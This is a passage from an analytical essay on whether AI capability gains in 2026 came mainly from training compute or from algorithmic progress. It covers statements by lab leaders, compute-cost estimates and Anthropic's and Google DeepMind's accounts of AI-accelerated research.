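Other measures of ability have not sped up nearly as much as the loss, and researchers disagree about why. Some mismatch is unsurprising, since GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 on the AECI, compared with o3's 149. The curve is good evidence that something about OpenAI's pretraining improved in 2026, but on its own it does not show whether hardware or algorithms drive progress.

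### Small training runs and large research budgets

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He said that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. But he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

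The statements are compatible because the first is about training compute and the second is mainly about experiments. Suppose a company trains its best model each year with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It also uses 10²⁷ FLOP a year, 20 times as much, on experiments, and finds methods that cut the training compute needed for a given capability tenfold. Effective compute has grown tenfold, entirely because of algorithms, since the training run stayed the same size. But the company could not have tested those methods without the compute it used for experiments. The share claim would be false for this company, but the dependence claim could still be true.

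Anthropic's final training runs could take a small part of its compute budget while experiments take a large one. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 31 million hours on one B200 chip running at 40% of its top speed. At an assumed price of $4 an hour, that would cost about $120 million, a little over 1% of what Josh You estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. Much of the remaining spending serves customers, and some trains other models.

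Kaplan also says that public estimates of the training compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Studies that rely on such estimates may therefore overstate hardware's contribution. Suppose a study compares an old model with one released two years later and finds a software gain of 6× a year, or 36× in total. If the study overestimated the newer model's compute threefold, the true gain is 108×, or about 10× a year.

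One of Kaplan's objections to Pachocki's proposal bears on the claim that algorithmic progress depends on processing power. According to Lorica, the objection is that companies that had to stop at a certain pretraining loss could use the time to find better ways of training. Kaplan evidently expects that algorithms could improve while pretraining stands still, but the companies would still have their chips for experiments. Anthropic also includes compute as a condition in *When AI builds itself*, where it writes that the growing use of AI in its research, taken far enough and "given enough compute", points to a system that could design its own successor, though it adds that this is not inevitable.

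A record of how much compute goes to experiments would help most. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began publishing how it allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well it can oversee AI agents. It calls the figures a snapshot and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. A snapshot shows the allocation at only one time, while Tadepalli's argument is about whether experiment compute grew faster after AI began to help. Testing that argument would require the same figures from before October 2025, or a series that continues through the next change of pace.

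### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speedup in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more organisational investment.

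This is further evidence that the amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of research. It also gives some support to the hardware view, since the one result that stood out came with extra compute. But the company also added people and effort, and nobody outside it can separate their effect from that of the chips.

By the end of November, the emphasis had changed. In an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The pace may have picked up during those weeks, but both accounts could be true even if it didn't. If the same progress takes 40% more research effort each year because ideas become harder to find, AI that makes researchers 40% more productive will keep progress steady. The company would then see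 no acceleration, even though its progress would have slowed without AI.
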